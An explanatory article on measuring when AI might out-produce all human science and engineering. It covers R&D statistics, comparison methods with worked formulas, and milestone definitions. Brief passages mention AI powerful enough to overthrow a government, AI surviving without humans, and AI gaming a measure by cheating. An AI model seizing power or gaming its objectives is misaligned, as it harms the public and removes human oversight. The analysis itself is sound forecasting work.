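# Whether AI could outperform all human science and engineering combined, and how that would be measured

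## What is being claimed, and how much science and engineering humans do

The aggregate threshold is the point at which artificial intelligence (AI) systems produce more scientific and engineering progress than all human researchers and engineers combined. Some developers and forecasters expect it within a few years. Others expect it much later, or expect AI to pass humans in one field at a time, with no single moment when it passes them overall. They disagree partly about the technology and partly about measurement, because nobody keeps an overall tally of humanity's yearly progress.

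The threshold is humanity's total output in science and engineering. Matching the best living chemist is a much lower bar, because any one chemist does only a tiny share of a year's chemistry. Whether an AI that good would change the total depends on how many copies people can run, at what speed and price, and on whether anyone can carry out the experiments it proposes. AI could also contribute more than humanity does while remaining worse than a good human expert at some parts of the work, if it does enough of the other parts. Tests that compare AI with individual experts are therefore only indirect evidence of whether it has reached the threshold.

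### Where the idea comes from

Early versions of the idea compared the machine with an individual person and treated its effect on science as a whole as a consequence. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined such a machine as one that far surpasses any man, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine than itself, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. In an earlier essay, Good (1962) suggested building a machine with the mind of a baby Newton, educating it, teaching it its own construction and asking it to design a larger and more economical successor. He wrote that the result would be "an explosive development in science".

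In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a collective superintelligence as many smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many general domains, vastly exceeds that of any mind or organisation existing in the early twenty-first century. The smaller intellects need not be machines. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, adds that collectives are best at work that divides into parallel parts. It gives the example of a person running at ten times normal speed, who would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching at once would find it only a bit sooner than one. Bostrom's requirement of a vast margin in many domains is stricter than the aggregate threshold, which requires only a lead in science and engineering. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, likewise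 describes artificial superintelligence as more capable than large organisations of humans.

The closest precursor to the aggregate threshold is PASTA, a Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement. Holden Karnofsky coined the name in 2021, in *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, for AI, whether one system or many, that can do essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. He focused on such AI because he thought the supply of human minds limits innovation and grows only slowly, while AI systems that could do the whole job could copy themselves, run at different speeds and find cheaper ways to make more AI systems. The additional systems would produce more ideas, some of which would lead to still more systems.

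PASTA is a range of abilities, though, whereas the threshold is an amount of output, and neither guarantees the other. If PASTA systems were so expensive that the world could afford only a handful, they might add about as much as a handful of good laboratories. Conversely, AI that still needed people for one step in ten might already account for most of the progress.

### Models, agents, copies and computing power

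Ordinary computing already allows the copying that Karnofsky describes. A model is a large set of numbers, together with a program that uses them to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Developers set these numbers by training the model. It starts in a random state and attempts a task many times, and the training program adjusts the numbers slightly after each result. The developer can then copy the trained model like any other file, and each running copy can work on a different problem. An agent is a model with a goal and some tools. Software lets it run programs, search the web or operate equipment, then gives it the results so that it can choose the next step.

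Computing power, or compute, is the amount of calculation a stock of chips can perform. It limits how large a model a company can train and how many copies it can run. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much compute, spending on hardware grows about 2.5 times, and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about three. Multiplying these gives a little over eleven, which they round down to tenfold annual growth in effective compute, meaning compute adjusted for better algorithms. They warn that each factor is uncertain. Ten times the effective compute does not necessarily produce ten times the research, since companies may use much of it for larger models that take more compute to run.

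### The human total

Human research grows at a very different pace. UNESCO's latest numbers of researchers appear in the UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (2026). The OECD (2026), an organisation of mostly rich countries, estimates world spending on research and development (R&D). The National Science Board's *The State of U.S. Science and Engineering 2026* (2026), prepared by a statistical centre at the US National Science Foundation, includes a count of papers. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, publishes patent figures in its *Patents highlights* and *Patent Cooperation Treaty Yearly Review 2026* (2026).

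| Measure | Latest world figure | Growth | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers, full-time equivalent | about 12 million (2023) | 4.4% a year, 2015–2023 | UN Statistics Division |
| R&D spending | $3.8 trillion (2024) | 4.9% a year after inflation, 2015–2023 | OECD; growth from UN Statistics Division |
| Science and engineering articles | 3.5 million (2024) | rising since 2014, mostly through China and India | National Science Board |
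| Patent applications | 3.7 million (2024) | about 4.7% a year, 2010–2024 | WIPO |
| International patent applications | 275,900 (2025) | 0.1% a year, 2020–2025 | WIPO |

The figure of 12 million researchers comes from multiplying UNESCO's 2023 rate of 1,486 researchers per million inhabitants, up from 1,141 in 2015, by a world population of about 8.1 billion. The count is in full-time equivalents, which measure working time instead of heads. Under the definition in Our World in Data's *Researchers in R&D per million people* (2026), a professor who spends 40% of her hours on research counts as 0.4 of a researcher. The total is approximate. UNESCO warns in *Goal 9*, its guide to the measure, of irregular surveys, patchy coverage of business and estimates that stand in for missing countries. A UNESCO report covered in Science|Business' *Number of scientists worldwide reaches 8.8M* (2021) gave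 8.8 million researchers for 2018. Projecting back from 12 million at today's growth rate gives about 9.7 million for that year, so an error of ten per cent in either direction would not be surprising.

The spending total depends heavily on how one converts currencies. The OECD's $3.8 trillion figure is based on purchasing power, or what money buys in each country. On that basis, China spent slightly more than the United States in 2024, but at market exchange rates it spent about half as much. WIPO's *End of Year Edition* (2025) puts world R&D in 2024 at $2.87 trillion, because it uses 2015 prices, and finds growth of close to 3% on the year before. Growth seems to have slowed. UNESCO puts it at 4.2% for 2023, below the average for the period, and in the OECD countries it was 2.6% in 2024.

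These totals show that AI could match individual workers without outperforming humanity as a whole. In 2016 Luke Muehlhauser, who was studying AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making body, proposed a test for "high-level machine intelligence". To pass, a machine would have to equal the median worker in 95% of occupations, after at most six months' training and at no more than 10,000 times the worker's cost. The median American in a science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM) job earns $80,000 a year, according to the National Science Board. A machine at Muehlhauser's cost limit would therefore cost $800 million a year, and the entire world R&D budget would pay for fewer than 5,000 of them. These machines would pass his test, but if each did only the work of one median worker, they would add very little to the work of 12 million people.

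Papers and patents come closer to measuring output, but both are easy to inflate. The National Science Board warns that AI-generated results and paper mills (businesses that produce fraudulent articles and sell authorship) may distort simple counts, so it also tracks the most-cited 1% of articles in each field. It cites research finding that the mills' output doubles every 1.5 years. WIPO's figures show that total patent applications have nearly doubled since 2010, and China's patent office received 1.8 million of the 3.7 million filed in 2024. International applications, which inventors file to seek protection in several countries at once, have hardly grown since 2020. The growth in total applications doesn't show that invention has grown as much, and a flood of AI submissions to journals or patent offices would be very weak evidence of scientific or engineering progress.

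### What the totals leave out

The largest group missing from the count of researchers is engineers who work outside R&D. Official statistics include engineers and managers who design and oversee R&D projects (OECD, 2026), but not engineers who keep a power station running or adapt a standard bridge design to a particular river. Across OECD countries, science, engineering and computing professionals make up about 7% of employment on average and researchers 1.1%, though the groups overlap. The National Science Board uses a much wider definition and counts 37 million STEM workers in the United States alone, three times the world's 12 million researchers. Comparing AI with those researchers alone would therefore be a far easier test than comparing it with all human engineering. The count of researchers also includes people in the social sciences and humanities, which is a smaller error in the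 other direction.

The count of researchers also leaves out technicians and other support staff, whom statistical agencies classify as R&D personnel but not as researchers. Researchers make up 68% of R&D personnel on average in the OECD figures, 88% in Sweden, 55% in Switzerland and 42% in China. If the average held worldwide, nearly 18 million people would work in R&D, and China's low share suggests the true number is higher. If AI replaced the researchers, people or machines would still have to do the technicians' work.

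Secrecy affects measures of output more than measures of input. Businesses account for 73% of R&D spending in OECD countries. The surveys capture much of their money and staff, but a company that finds a better way to etch a chip or stabilise a vaccine may keep it as a trade secret instead of publishing or patenting it. A count of published discoveries will therefore understate industrial engineering, whether humans or AI do it.

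World research spending comes to around $300,000 per researcher per year, which pays for laboratories, materials and support staff as well as salaries. This figure leaves out earlier spending on telescopes, particle accelerators and databases, which yield results for decades. Every project also builds on what earlier generations wrote down. AI models learn from the same writings, which makes it harder to decide whether to credit a discovery to AI or to humans. More people and money also don't bring a proportional increase in discoveries, since discoveries per researcher appear to have fallen in many fields.

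### Science and engineering

The distinction between finding things out (science) and making things work (engineering) resembles the one statisticians draw within R&D. They divide it into basic research, which seeks knowledge for its own sake; applied research, which seeks knowledge for a practical purpose; and experimental development, which uses existing knowledge to make or improve products and processes. Experimental development accounted for 67% of American R&D spending in 2024, according to the National Science Board. Businesses carry out 77% of the country's R&D and devote 6% of their own R&D to basic research. Universities devote 63% of theirs to basic research, but they spent only $118 billion of a national total of about $1 trillion.

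So AI could overtake humans at scientific discovery while people still did most of the work that R&D money now pays for. Science and engineering are connected, and the 326,000 patents that the United States granted in 2024 contain about 642,000 citations to scientific articles. But the effects of basic research can take many years to appear, so a lead in science might not show up in engineering until long afterwards. AI could also overtake humans in engineering first. American businesses spent $302 billion on software R&D in 2023, more than on biotechnology, AI and nanotechnology combined, and a programmer can often test new code in minutes. AI might pass human engineers in software while people still did most of the work of finding out how cells age or what dark matter is.

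## What it would mean to outperform humanity as a whole

Even a complete record of each year's discoveries and inventions would not show whether AI had passed the aggregate threshold, because people and AI systems produce much of that work together. For example, a chemist chooses a problem, a model proposes a molecule, a technician makes it, and the model helps interpret the result. AI's contribution could be measured by what it would do alone, by how much faster research goes with it than without it, or by whether losing AI would damage research more than losing the people. The same AI could match humanity on one of these measures and be far behind on another.

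### Three comparisons

The AI-alone comparison sets what AI would achieve without human researchers against what humans would achieve without AI. This is the most literal reading of "outperform", but the answer depends on which other people remain. If technicians, builders and power-station engineers stay, AI can plan experiments for them to carry out. In the extreme case, where no humans remain, AI would have to be self-sufficient. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and the writer Timothy B. Lee discuss "self-sufficient AI", meaning AI systems that could keep increasing their own population if every human died. AI might do more research than humanity long before it could mine copper, make chips and repair power lines without help, so self-sufficiency is too strict a test for the aggregate threshold.

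The with-and-without comparison measures what humans and AI achieve together against what humans would achieve without AI. If the joint total is twice as large, AI has added as much as humanity would have produced by itself. This is the easiest comparison to estimate, because researchers can at least observe the joint total and look back at the pace of progress before AI. But a tool can double what its users achieve without outperforming them. Microbiologists surely achieve more than twice as much with microscopes as they would without them.

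The removal comparison is between how much current research progress would fall without the AI and how much it would fall without the human researchers. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra uses "parity" for the point at which losing the AI would do more harm. She places parity between two other milestones, "adequacy" and "supremacy". At adequacy, machines can make some progress in a sector without people, however slowly. At supremacy, output would rise if the people left, as in chess, where the best a human partner can do is defer to the computer on every move.

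The two losses need not add up to 100%. In Cotra's example of farming, the whole harvest would be lost without people, because tractors and combine harvesters would stand idle. She thinks yields would probably fall by well over 90% without machines. Crediting each side with the output that would be lost without it would therefore count nearly all of the harvest twice.

### A worked example

A small formula shows how far apart the answers can be. Let H stand for human research effort and A for AI effort, in units such that one unit of either produces one unit of output by itself. Humanity's total effort is H = 1. Suppose that together they produce

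output = (√H + √A)²

Multiplying this out gives H + A + 2√(H × A). H and A are what each side would produce alone, and 2√(H × A) is the extra output from working together.

AI doubles total output when 1 + √A = √2, which makes A about 0.17. This AI adds as much as humanity produces alone on the with-and-without comparison, but does 17% of humanity's work on the AI-alone comparison. Removing the AI would cut output by half, from 2 to 1, while removing the human researchers would cut it by 91%, from 2 to 0.17. AI matches humanity on the AI-alone and removal comparisons only at A = 1, when the joint total is four times what humans would produce alone.

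In this formula, and in any other where each side, after losing the other, produces exactly what it would have produced on its own, the AI-alone and removal comparisons always agree about which side is ahead. Real research probably wouldn't meet that condition, so the removal comparison would partly measure how much humans had come to depend on AI. For example, programmers who had spent years directing AI agents might write worse code than programmers who had never used one, at least until they had practised. If a sudden withdrawal of AI left humans producing 0.8 instead of 1, AI would reach parity in the removal comparison at A = 0.8, before it could match a humanity that had never relied on it.

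Suppose instead that output is √(H × A), so that neither side can produce anything without the other. With one unit of each, output is 1, and removing either leaves 0, so each could be credited with all the output. Adding more AI doesn't change this. A millionfold increase in A raises output a thousandfold, but removing either side still leaves nothing. The with-and-without comparison doesn't work either, because humans alone produce zero and there is nothing to double. This formula can't be right for science as a whole, because people did science before there was any AI. It may suit a project in which only AI can produce the design and only people can build it.

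Simple addition, H + A, removes the disagreement. At A = 1, AI alone matches humans alone, the total is double what humans would produce, and removing either side would halve the total. This is the only one of the three formulas that gives "AI does half of all science" a plain meaning.

| Output | AI alone matches humans alone | AI doubles the human total | Losing either side costs the same |
|---|---|---|---|
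| H + A | A = 1 | A = 1 | A = 1 |
| (√H + √A)² | A = 1 | A = 0.17 | A = 1 |
| √(H × A) | any A (both produce 0) | no answer | any A |

All three are cases of a standard economic formula. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) uses it to combine human and AI cognitive work into a total, S:

S = (βH^ω + (1 − β)A^ω)^(1/ω)

Here β is the weight on human work, and ω describes how easily one side can replace the other. With equal weights, and apart from a constant factor, ω = 1 gives simple addition, ω = ½ gives the worked example, and the product formula is the limit as ω approaches zero. The results are very sensitive to ω. In the units of the worked example, AI doubles the human total at ω = ¾ once it can do 60% of humanity's work by itself. At ω = ¼ it needs to do only 0.13%. The paper predicts that AI will begin as a tool that complements people and later become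 able to replace them in all essential tasks. If so, the three comparisons should give more similar results as AI improves, but for now a doubling of output is weak evidence of what AI could do by itself.

The Shapley value is a rule from game theory for dividing joint output among contributors. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) describes it as adding contributors one at a time in random order and crediting each with the average increase it brings. At A = 0.17 in the worked example, AI adds 0.17 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second. The average is 0.59 out of a total of 2, or 29%. The shares always sum to the total, which removes the double claim. Under the product formula, though, each side gets exactly half however large A becomes, so AI could multiply output a thousandfold and still get only half the credit.

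### Effort and progress

The formulas so far assume that doubling human and AI effort doubles output, which may not be true of research. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the economist Phil Trammell (2026) points out that doubling everything in a factory at least doubles its goods, while two research teams that do the same work produce two copies of the same paper, and the second is nearly worthless.

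Suppose that progress is the square root of total effort, so that doubling progress takes four times the effort. If AI and human effort simply add, AI alone still matches humans alone at A = 1, but doubling total progress now takes A = 3. The with-and-without comparison, which was the easiest to pass in the worked example, is the hardest here. The result therefore depends on whether one counts the work AI does or the progress that follows, which is a separate issue from how to convert computing power into labour.

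AI research already provides a rough example. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR estimated Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. They infer that AI had raised the pace to 1.7 times its historical level. That would be most of the way to a doubling at one company, but outsiders cannot check how much of the change was due to AI because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

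The implied increase in labour is much larger. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reasons that progress also comes from more training compute, so algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, she calculates, labour must grow by the square of that factor, or about four to nine times. Because the easiest ideas are found first, she settles on roughly ten times, equivalent to every researcher working ten times as fast. Yet AI research agents may still score close to zero on the AI-alone comparison. In her Planned Obsolescence post on the milestones, Cotra guessed that giant teams of them would probably get stuck within weeks if humans could do none of the work.

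### The moving baseline

All three comparisons involve humans without AI, and such humans are becoming hard to find. People who use AI are more capable than people who don't, so any standard relative to human performance rises as AI improves. Genewein and colleagues point out that, in the extreme case, humans could in principle match a superintelligence at any task by building one and giving it the task.

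The worked example has the same difficulty. Humans equipped with AI produce (1 + √A)², which is always more than the A that AI produces alone. An AI a hundred times as productive as all of humanity would produce 100 by itself and 121 with human help. An AI therefore cannot outperform humanity equipped with that same AI unless human involvement reduces its output.

The usual remedy is to let the humans use only old technology. Ryan Greenblatt's *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D* limits human experts to AI that was available by January 2023, because if they could defer to a newer system, the AI would be compared with itself. Anthropic instead uses a past pace of work as its baseline. According to Cotra, part of its threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" is twice the fastest pace the company sustained before AI contributed much to the research.

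Experiments can unintentionally lose their no-AI baseline. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours of active working time to make a model-training script run faster. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This ratio measures the gain from one AI model over another, since nobody in the comparison worked without AI. Multiplying a series of such ratios might eventually allow a comparison between today's models and working without AI, but the errors would multiply too. Recruiting a group to work without AI is also getting harder, because many programmers no longer want to work that way, even for a study.

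The human total would change even if nobody used AI. At the recent growth rate of 4.4% a year, the world would have about a third more researchers in 2030 than in 2023. AI in 2030 could therefore produce more than researchers did in 2023 and still fall short of what the larger 2030 workforce would have produced without it. The relevant comparison for the aggregate threshold is with this hypothetical 2030 output, which nobody can observe.

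### Google DeepMind's two definitions

Genewein and colleagues choose a much more specific human opponent for artificial superintelligence (ASI). They imagine groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, with the technology, education and textbooks of 2010. They compare a group of this size to an entire specialised research field or a large corporation. An ASI must reliably outperform such groups in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. They judge that these restrictions would prevent the group from first building an ASI to solve the problem.

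The definition limits the humans' equipment but not the AI's. An AI with the latest gene sequencers and protein databases might beat experts from 2010 partly because it had better equipment. A fairer contest would give both sides the same equipment. Any result would also be an estimate because nobody can assemble the human group, so practical tests need a baseline that people can observe.

The DeepMind paper also considers a "human obsolescence" definition, under which an AI would count as ASI if adding a large group of humans to it made virtually no difference to its performance. This definition doesn't require imagining experts from 2010, but it sets a very high standard. In the worked example, humanity's help still adds 21% to the AI's output when the AI is 100 times as productive as humanity (A = 100), and the gain falls to 2% only at about A = 10,000. If the two outputs were simply added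 together, the gain would fall to 2% at A = 50.

Genewein and colleagues decide against this definition. They note that it sets the bar higher, possibly much higher if humans can keep using AI to become more capable. It also makes it easy to overlook that people would still have to use the AI to produce things they find useful and worthwhile, even if they could add no thinking of their own. The AI-alone comparison has a similar weakness, because someone has to decide whether a malaria vaccine is worth more than a thousand new theorems. If that decision is part of research, an AI that leaves it to people isn't doing all of the research.

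The definition they adopt requires less total work than the aggregate threshold does. If "tens of thousands" means 50,000 experts, the group is about 0.4% of the world's 12 million researchers, and ten years of its work comes to 500,000 expert-years. An AI that finished that work in one year would match the annual output of about 4% of the world's researchers, or somewhat more, since well-coordinated experts should achieve more per head than ordinary researchers do. To match all 12 million, it would have to handle about two dozen problems of that size at once. An ASI may consist of millions of copies, but the definition doesn't require it to work on many such problems in parallel.

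The same definition requires more breadth than the aggregate threshold does. An ASI must win at virtually all tasks in virtually all domains of human activity, including many that have nothing to do with science. Genewein and colleagues therefore rule out AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, because it is superhuman in only one domain. The aggregate threshold is a total, so AlphaFold's predictions count towards it, and AI with an enormous output in mathematics, software and drug design could pass even if it were very bad at geological fieldwork. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) also requires AI to far surpass humans across all domains, although it defines superintelligence as outperforming collective human expertise, which sounds almost the same as the aggregate threshold.

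### Where SAR and TED-AI fall

Many forecasts concern two milestones that are narrower or smaller than the aggregate threshold. One is the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). Lifland and colleagues say SAR arrives roughly when a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than have a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. This comparison considers AI working alone, and covers only AI research at one company. It is more demanding than Cotra's parity because the AI has to beat the world's best researchers, not just the company's own staff.

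AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), an earlier forecast from the same group, defines SAR more exactly. Placed in a present-day project and using 1% of the company's compute, the AI must show as much "research taste" as a staff whose members are all as skilled as the best researcher. Research taste is the ability to choose directions, select experiments and learn from the results. With 5% of the compute, the AI must also be able to replace all the human coders, assuming they work without AI.

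Passing that test would show almost nothing about AI's share of science as a whole. Even a company with 5,000 researchers employs only 0.04% of the world's researchers, and SAR could arrive while AI contributed very little to botany or bridge-building. SAR matters to the aggregate threshold indirectly, because automated AI research might soon produce AI that is much better at other subjects.

In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra quotes her own definition of "full automation of AI R&D", which requires that a leading company's technical progress would slow by less than 25% if it fired all its technical staff. If AI research followed the worked example, the AI alone would have to produce about 42 times as much as the staff alone to meet this definition. If the two outputs simply added together, three times as much would be enough. Cotra describes the 25% figure as arbitrary, and the example shows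 that the choice of figure can matter a lot.

The other milestone, Top-Expert-Dominating AI or TED-AI, is far broader. In *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D*, Greenblatt defined it as AI that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks people can do remotely, at least twice as fast and at no more than five times the cost. He thought SAR probably required less. AI Futures Project requires TED-AI to be able to automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. It must be able to do any 10% of those jobs with half of the country's AI-relevant compute, but it need not do them all at once.

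| Milestone | Human opponent | Range of work | Amount of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAR (Lifland and colleagues) | the world's best AI researchers, without AI | AI research | one company's |
| TED-AI (AI Futures Project) | top experts | virtually all remote work | any tenth of US remote jobs, on half the country's AI compute |
| ASI (Genewein and colleagues) | tens of thousands of coordinated experts with 2010 technology | virtually all human activity | a field's ten-year effort in about a year |
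| Aggregate threshold | all human researchers and engineers | science and engineering, as a total | everything they produce |

Unlike DeepMind's definition of ASI, AI Futures Project's compares AI with individual humans. It requires an AI to be twice as far above the best humans as those humans are above the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. The definition doesn't specify how much science such an AI would produce.

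TED-AI could likewise fall short of the aggregate threshold if companies ran too few copies or used most of them for accounting and customer service. Remote work also excludes handling cells in a laboratory, drilling for rock samples and building a reactor, although AI could direct people who did those things.

TED-AI is harder to apply to engineering because engineers rely on specialised experience. A commenter on Greenblatt's post objected that engineers deep in the chip supply chain know their particular operations in detail, and that an AI might need to learn from them for about a month before it could take over. That could delay TED-AI, strictly defined, until long after AI had seemed as clever as the best experts. Greenblatt replied that he now excludes such narrow experience when he uses the term. The aggregate threshold has to include this experience, because so much engineering depends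 on it.

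## The view that the threshold is a few years away

Most people who expect AI to pass the aggregate threshold soon think it will master AI research first and that the other sciences will follow. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), the philosopher Dan Williams divides their position into three claims. Within a few years AI will automate most of the work of building better AI. The feedback will quickly produce systems far more capable than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. Those systems will then transform the world soon after they arrive. The aggregate threshold needs a slightly different set of claims, because it also depends on how many AI systems there are:

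1. AI comes to match the best human AI researchers.
2. Automated AI research makes AI improve much faster.
3. The faster progress leads to AI at the level of the best human experts in every field.
4. Companies can copy such AI and run it in numbers that exceed the human research workforce.

A chain of claims like this is less likely to hold than it may seem to someone who finds each step plausible. Someone who gave each claim an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would give all four together a 41% chance. If one of the claims failed, AI could still pass the threshold by some slower route.

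### Matching the best AI researchers

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, argued for the first three claims on 13 November 2026 in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Earlier in the year he would have said that superintelligence was at least "the better part of a decade" away, but he changed his mind over about three months. He now thinks AI will equal the best humans at AI research within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field soon after that, by 2030 and plausibly in 2027.

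Some of his evidence comes from inside AI companies, including METR's finding that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before. At OpenAI, the 10% of researchers who used AI most each used about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day at the start of the summer and over $7,000 worth by the end of August. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. The last two statistics measure how much researchers rely on AI. A researcher could use seven times as much AI and get only a little more done, and people still led nearly three-quarters of the work at Anthropic.

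Mathematics seems to have influenced him more. Patel recalls that in 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. In autumn 2026 an OpenAI model took 88 hours to solve the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow.

The philosopher Toby Ord objects that AI is automating proof, but there is very little evidence it can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel accepts that AI has done best where results are easy to check, as in the search for counterexamples. He replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without the abilities Ord finds missing, and that AI research needs them less than mathematics does. Mathematicians want understanding, so they value a new concept such as group theory more than a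 long list of settled conjectures. AI companies mainly want training methods that work, whether or not anyone can explain why, so an AI that could only solve well-defined problems would be much more useful to them than to mathematicians.

Patel's example is the transformer, the 2017 design that today's language models are based on. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks someone could have invented it two years earlier. Researchers already knew about attention, a technique that lets a model draw on distant parts of its input, and saw it as a way to do more of the training in parallel. Patel thinks AI is well suited to combining ideas from neighbouring areas like this. But Douglas knows in hindsight which ideas to combine, while a researcher in 2015 had to pick them out from many that led nowhere. A fairer test would be to train a model only on work from before 2015 and see whether it came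 up with the transformer.

Checking a result can also take far more time and computing in AI research than in mathematics. A task is verifiable if people can check its result easily and reliably. A computer can often check a formal proof in minutes, but a training method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, and finding out may take weeks on thousands of chips. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks a model could train its own successor from start to finish within a year or two, at least as a proof of concept on a smaller model. He writes in *Import AI 455* (2026) that this may be harder for the most advanced models because they cost much more and depend on the hard work of many people.

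The first claim would fail if AI could do the engineering but not choose what to try. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects roughly this in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026). He agrees that within a few years models will be superhuman at the engineering needed to run large groups of chips, which will make experiments far easier. But he doesn't think this will make the models very different in nature, and he expects good ideas to become more valuable relative to good execution. AI might then do nearly all the hours of work in AI research but still depend on a few people for direction. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* reported in the second half of 2026 that people still chose the research goals, validated the results and oversaw the computing.

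### How much faster AI would have to improve

Whether automated research would keep accelerating depends on how quickly improvements become harder to find. Suppose that doubling AI's efficiency lets a company do twice as much AI research on the same chips. If the next doubling takes less than twice as much work as the last, it will arrive sooner, and progress will speed up. If it takes four times as much work, it will take twice as long. Genewein and colleagues say that recursive self-improvement could in theory produce hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises until the quantity becomes infinite at a definite date. They add that real systems usually hit limits long before then, and that nobody knows where those limits lie for AI research.

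Patel's prediction doesn't require anything so extreme. In a follow-up published on 24 November, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he imagines automated researchers making as much progress in one year as was made between GPT-3 and GPT-6. OpenAI released those models in 2020 and 2026, so AI would have to improve about six times as fast as its average over those years.

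The algorithms would have to improve faster still. According to Genewein and colleagues, the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, and better algorithms have added a threefold annual gain. Together these multiply effective compute by about three million over six years. To get the same increase in one year, hardware might again supply a factor of four, but algorithms would have to supply the remaining factor of about 750,000, which is twelve years of progress at the old rate. With a higher estimate that the same paper cites, a sixfold gain a year, the same calculation gives about ten years. This rough measure suggests that for Patel to be right, research on algorithms would have to go ten or twelve times as fast as in the past.

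A shortage of chips could prevent such a speed-up even if AI researchers were excellent. If a company had a hundred times as many researchers but only four times as much compute, each researcher would have 4% as much compute for experiments as before. The AI researchers would have to choose their experiments much better than people do, or learn much more from small ones.

### From AI research to every field

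A reader who used AI every day in his job told Patel that he saw nothing like what the essay described. Patel largely agreed with him about current models. He had spent a year and a half arguing that their lack of basic learning abilities limits their usefulness, and he still thinks they are worse than humans at almost everything. He says GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't edit his videos. His argument only requires AI to become very good at making better AI. GPT-6 is far better than GPT-3 at nearly everything, so he expects another jump of that size to produce systems that are as generally capable as people and would soon overtake them.

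Cindy Wu raised a harder objection, that Patel had ignored the problem of deciding what to measure. AI can improve a score quickly, but someone has to turn a vague goal into a score that the AI can't raise by cheating, and she thinks this is most of the work. Patel answers that good measures of general ability already exist, such as how well a model predicts text that its developers kept out of its training. He also suggests testing how fast an AI masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether an AI trained only on writing from before 1700 could work out general relativity. Methods invented for one purpose also often help with others. For example, researchers designed the transformer for translation, and it later proved good at generating images.

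This is a good reason to expect better learning methods to help in many fields, but a weaker reason to expect AI to match the best experts in all of them. A model could do very well on Patel's measures and still be bad at predicting which cancer drug deserves a trial. Even a model that learns extremely well would have to acquire the experience engineers have with particular factories and machines.

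Wu also argued that AI needs data that somebody must create. Patel and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, compared the text collections and model designs that researchers used between 2019 and 2026. They found that better data explained more of the progress than better designs did in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text. The data had improved mainly because researchers filtered it better and generated more artificial text. Machine-learning researchers can do both without expertise in other fields, so Patel expects automated researchers to manage it too. But the comparison covered only public text collections, and companies also pay doctors, lawyers and scientists to write tasks and answers for later stages of training. If a model's skill in medicine depends on that material, automating machine-learning researchers won't be enough to produce it.

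Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, argued in an interview that humans might have very little chance of competing with an AI trained entirely inside a data centre (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He gave a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. However, an AI might overthrow a government through hacking, persuasion and planning while knowing less than the best experts about soil or turbine blades.

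Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, expects AI to advance quickly from AI research to other fields. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he reasons that a company with a Superhuman AI Researcher could use it to build better AI, and would quickly get a TED-AI or a superintelligence. But he puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%, and worries that some people now treat full superintelligence that year as the baseline. Ege Erdil expects slower progress, with a median date of 2040 for full automation, but in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026) he gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029.

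### Why many AIs might outdo as many humans

The fourth claim is about numbers. Supporters of the argument think a million AI experts would achieve more than a million human ones. Genewein and colleagues list advantages of digital minds that grow as computing power increases:

- **Speed.** Today's models can take in several books in seconds. More compute lets a model think faster, or follow more lines of thought at once.
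- **Memory.** AI can keep far more material in mind than a person can, and existing models have already memorised large parts of the internet.
- **Copying.** A developer can copy an AI along with everything it has learned on the job, then pause or restart the copies as needed. An AI that had spent a month learning to use a telescope could become a thousand experienced observers the same day.
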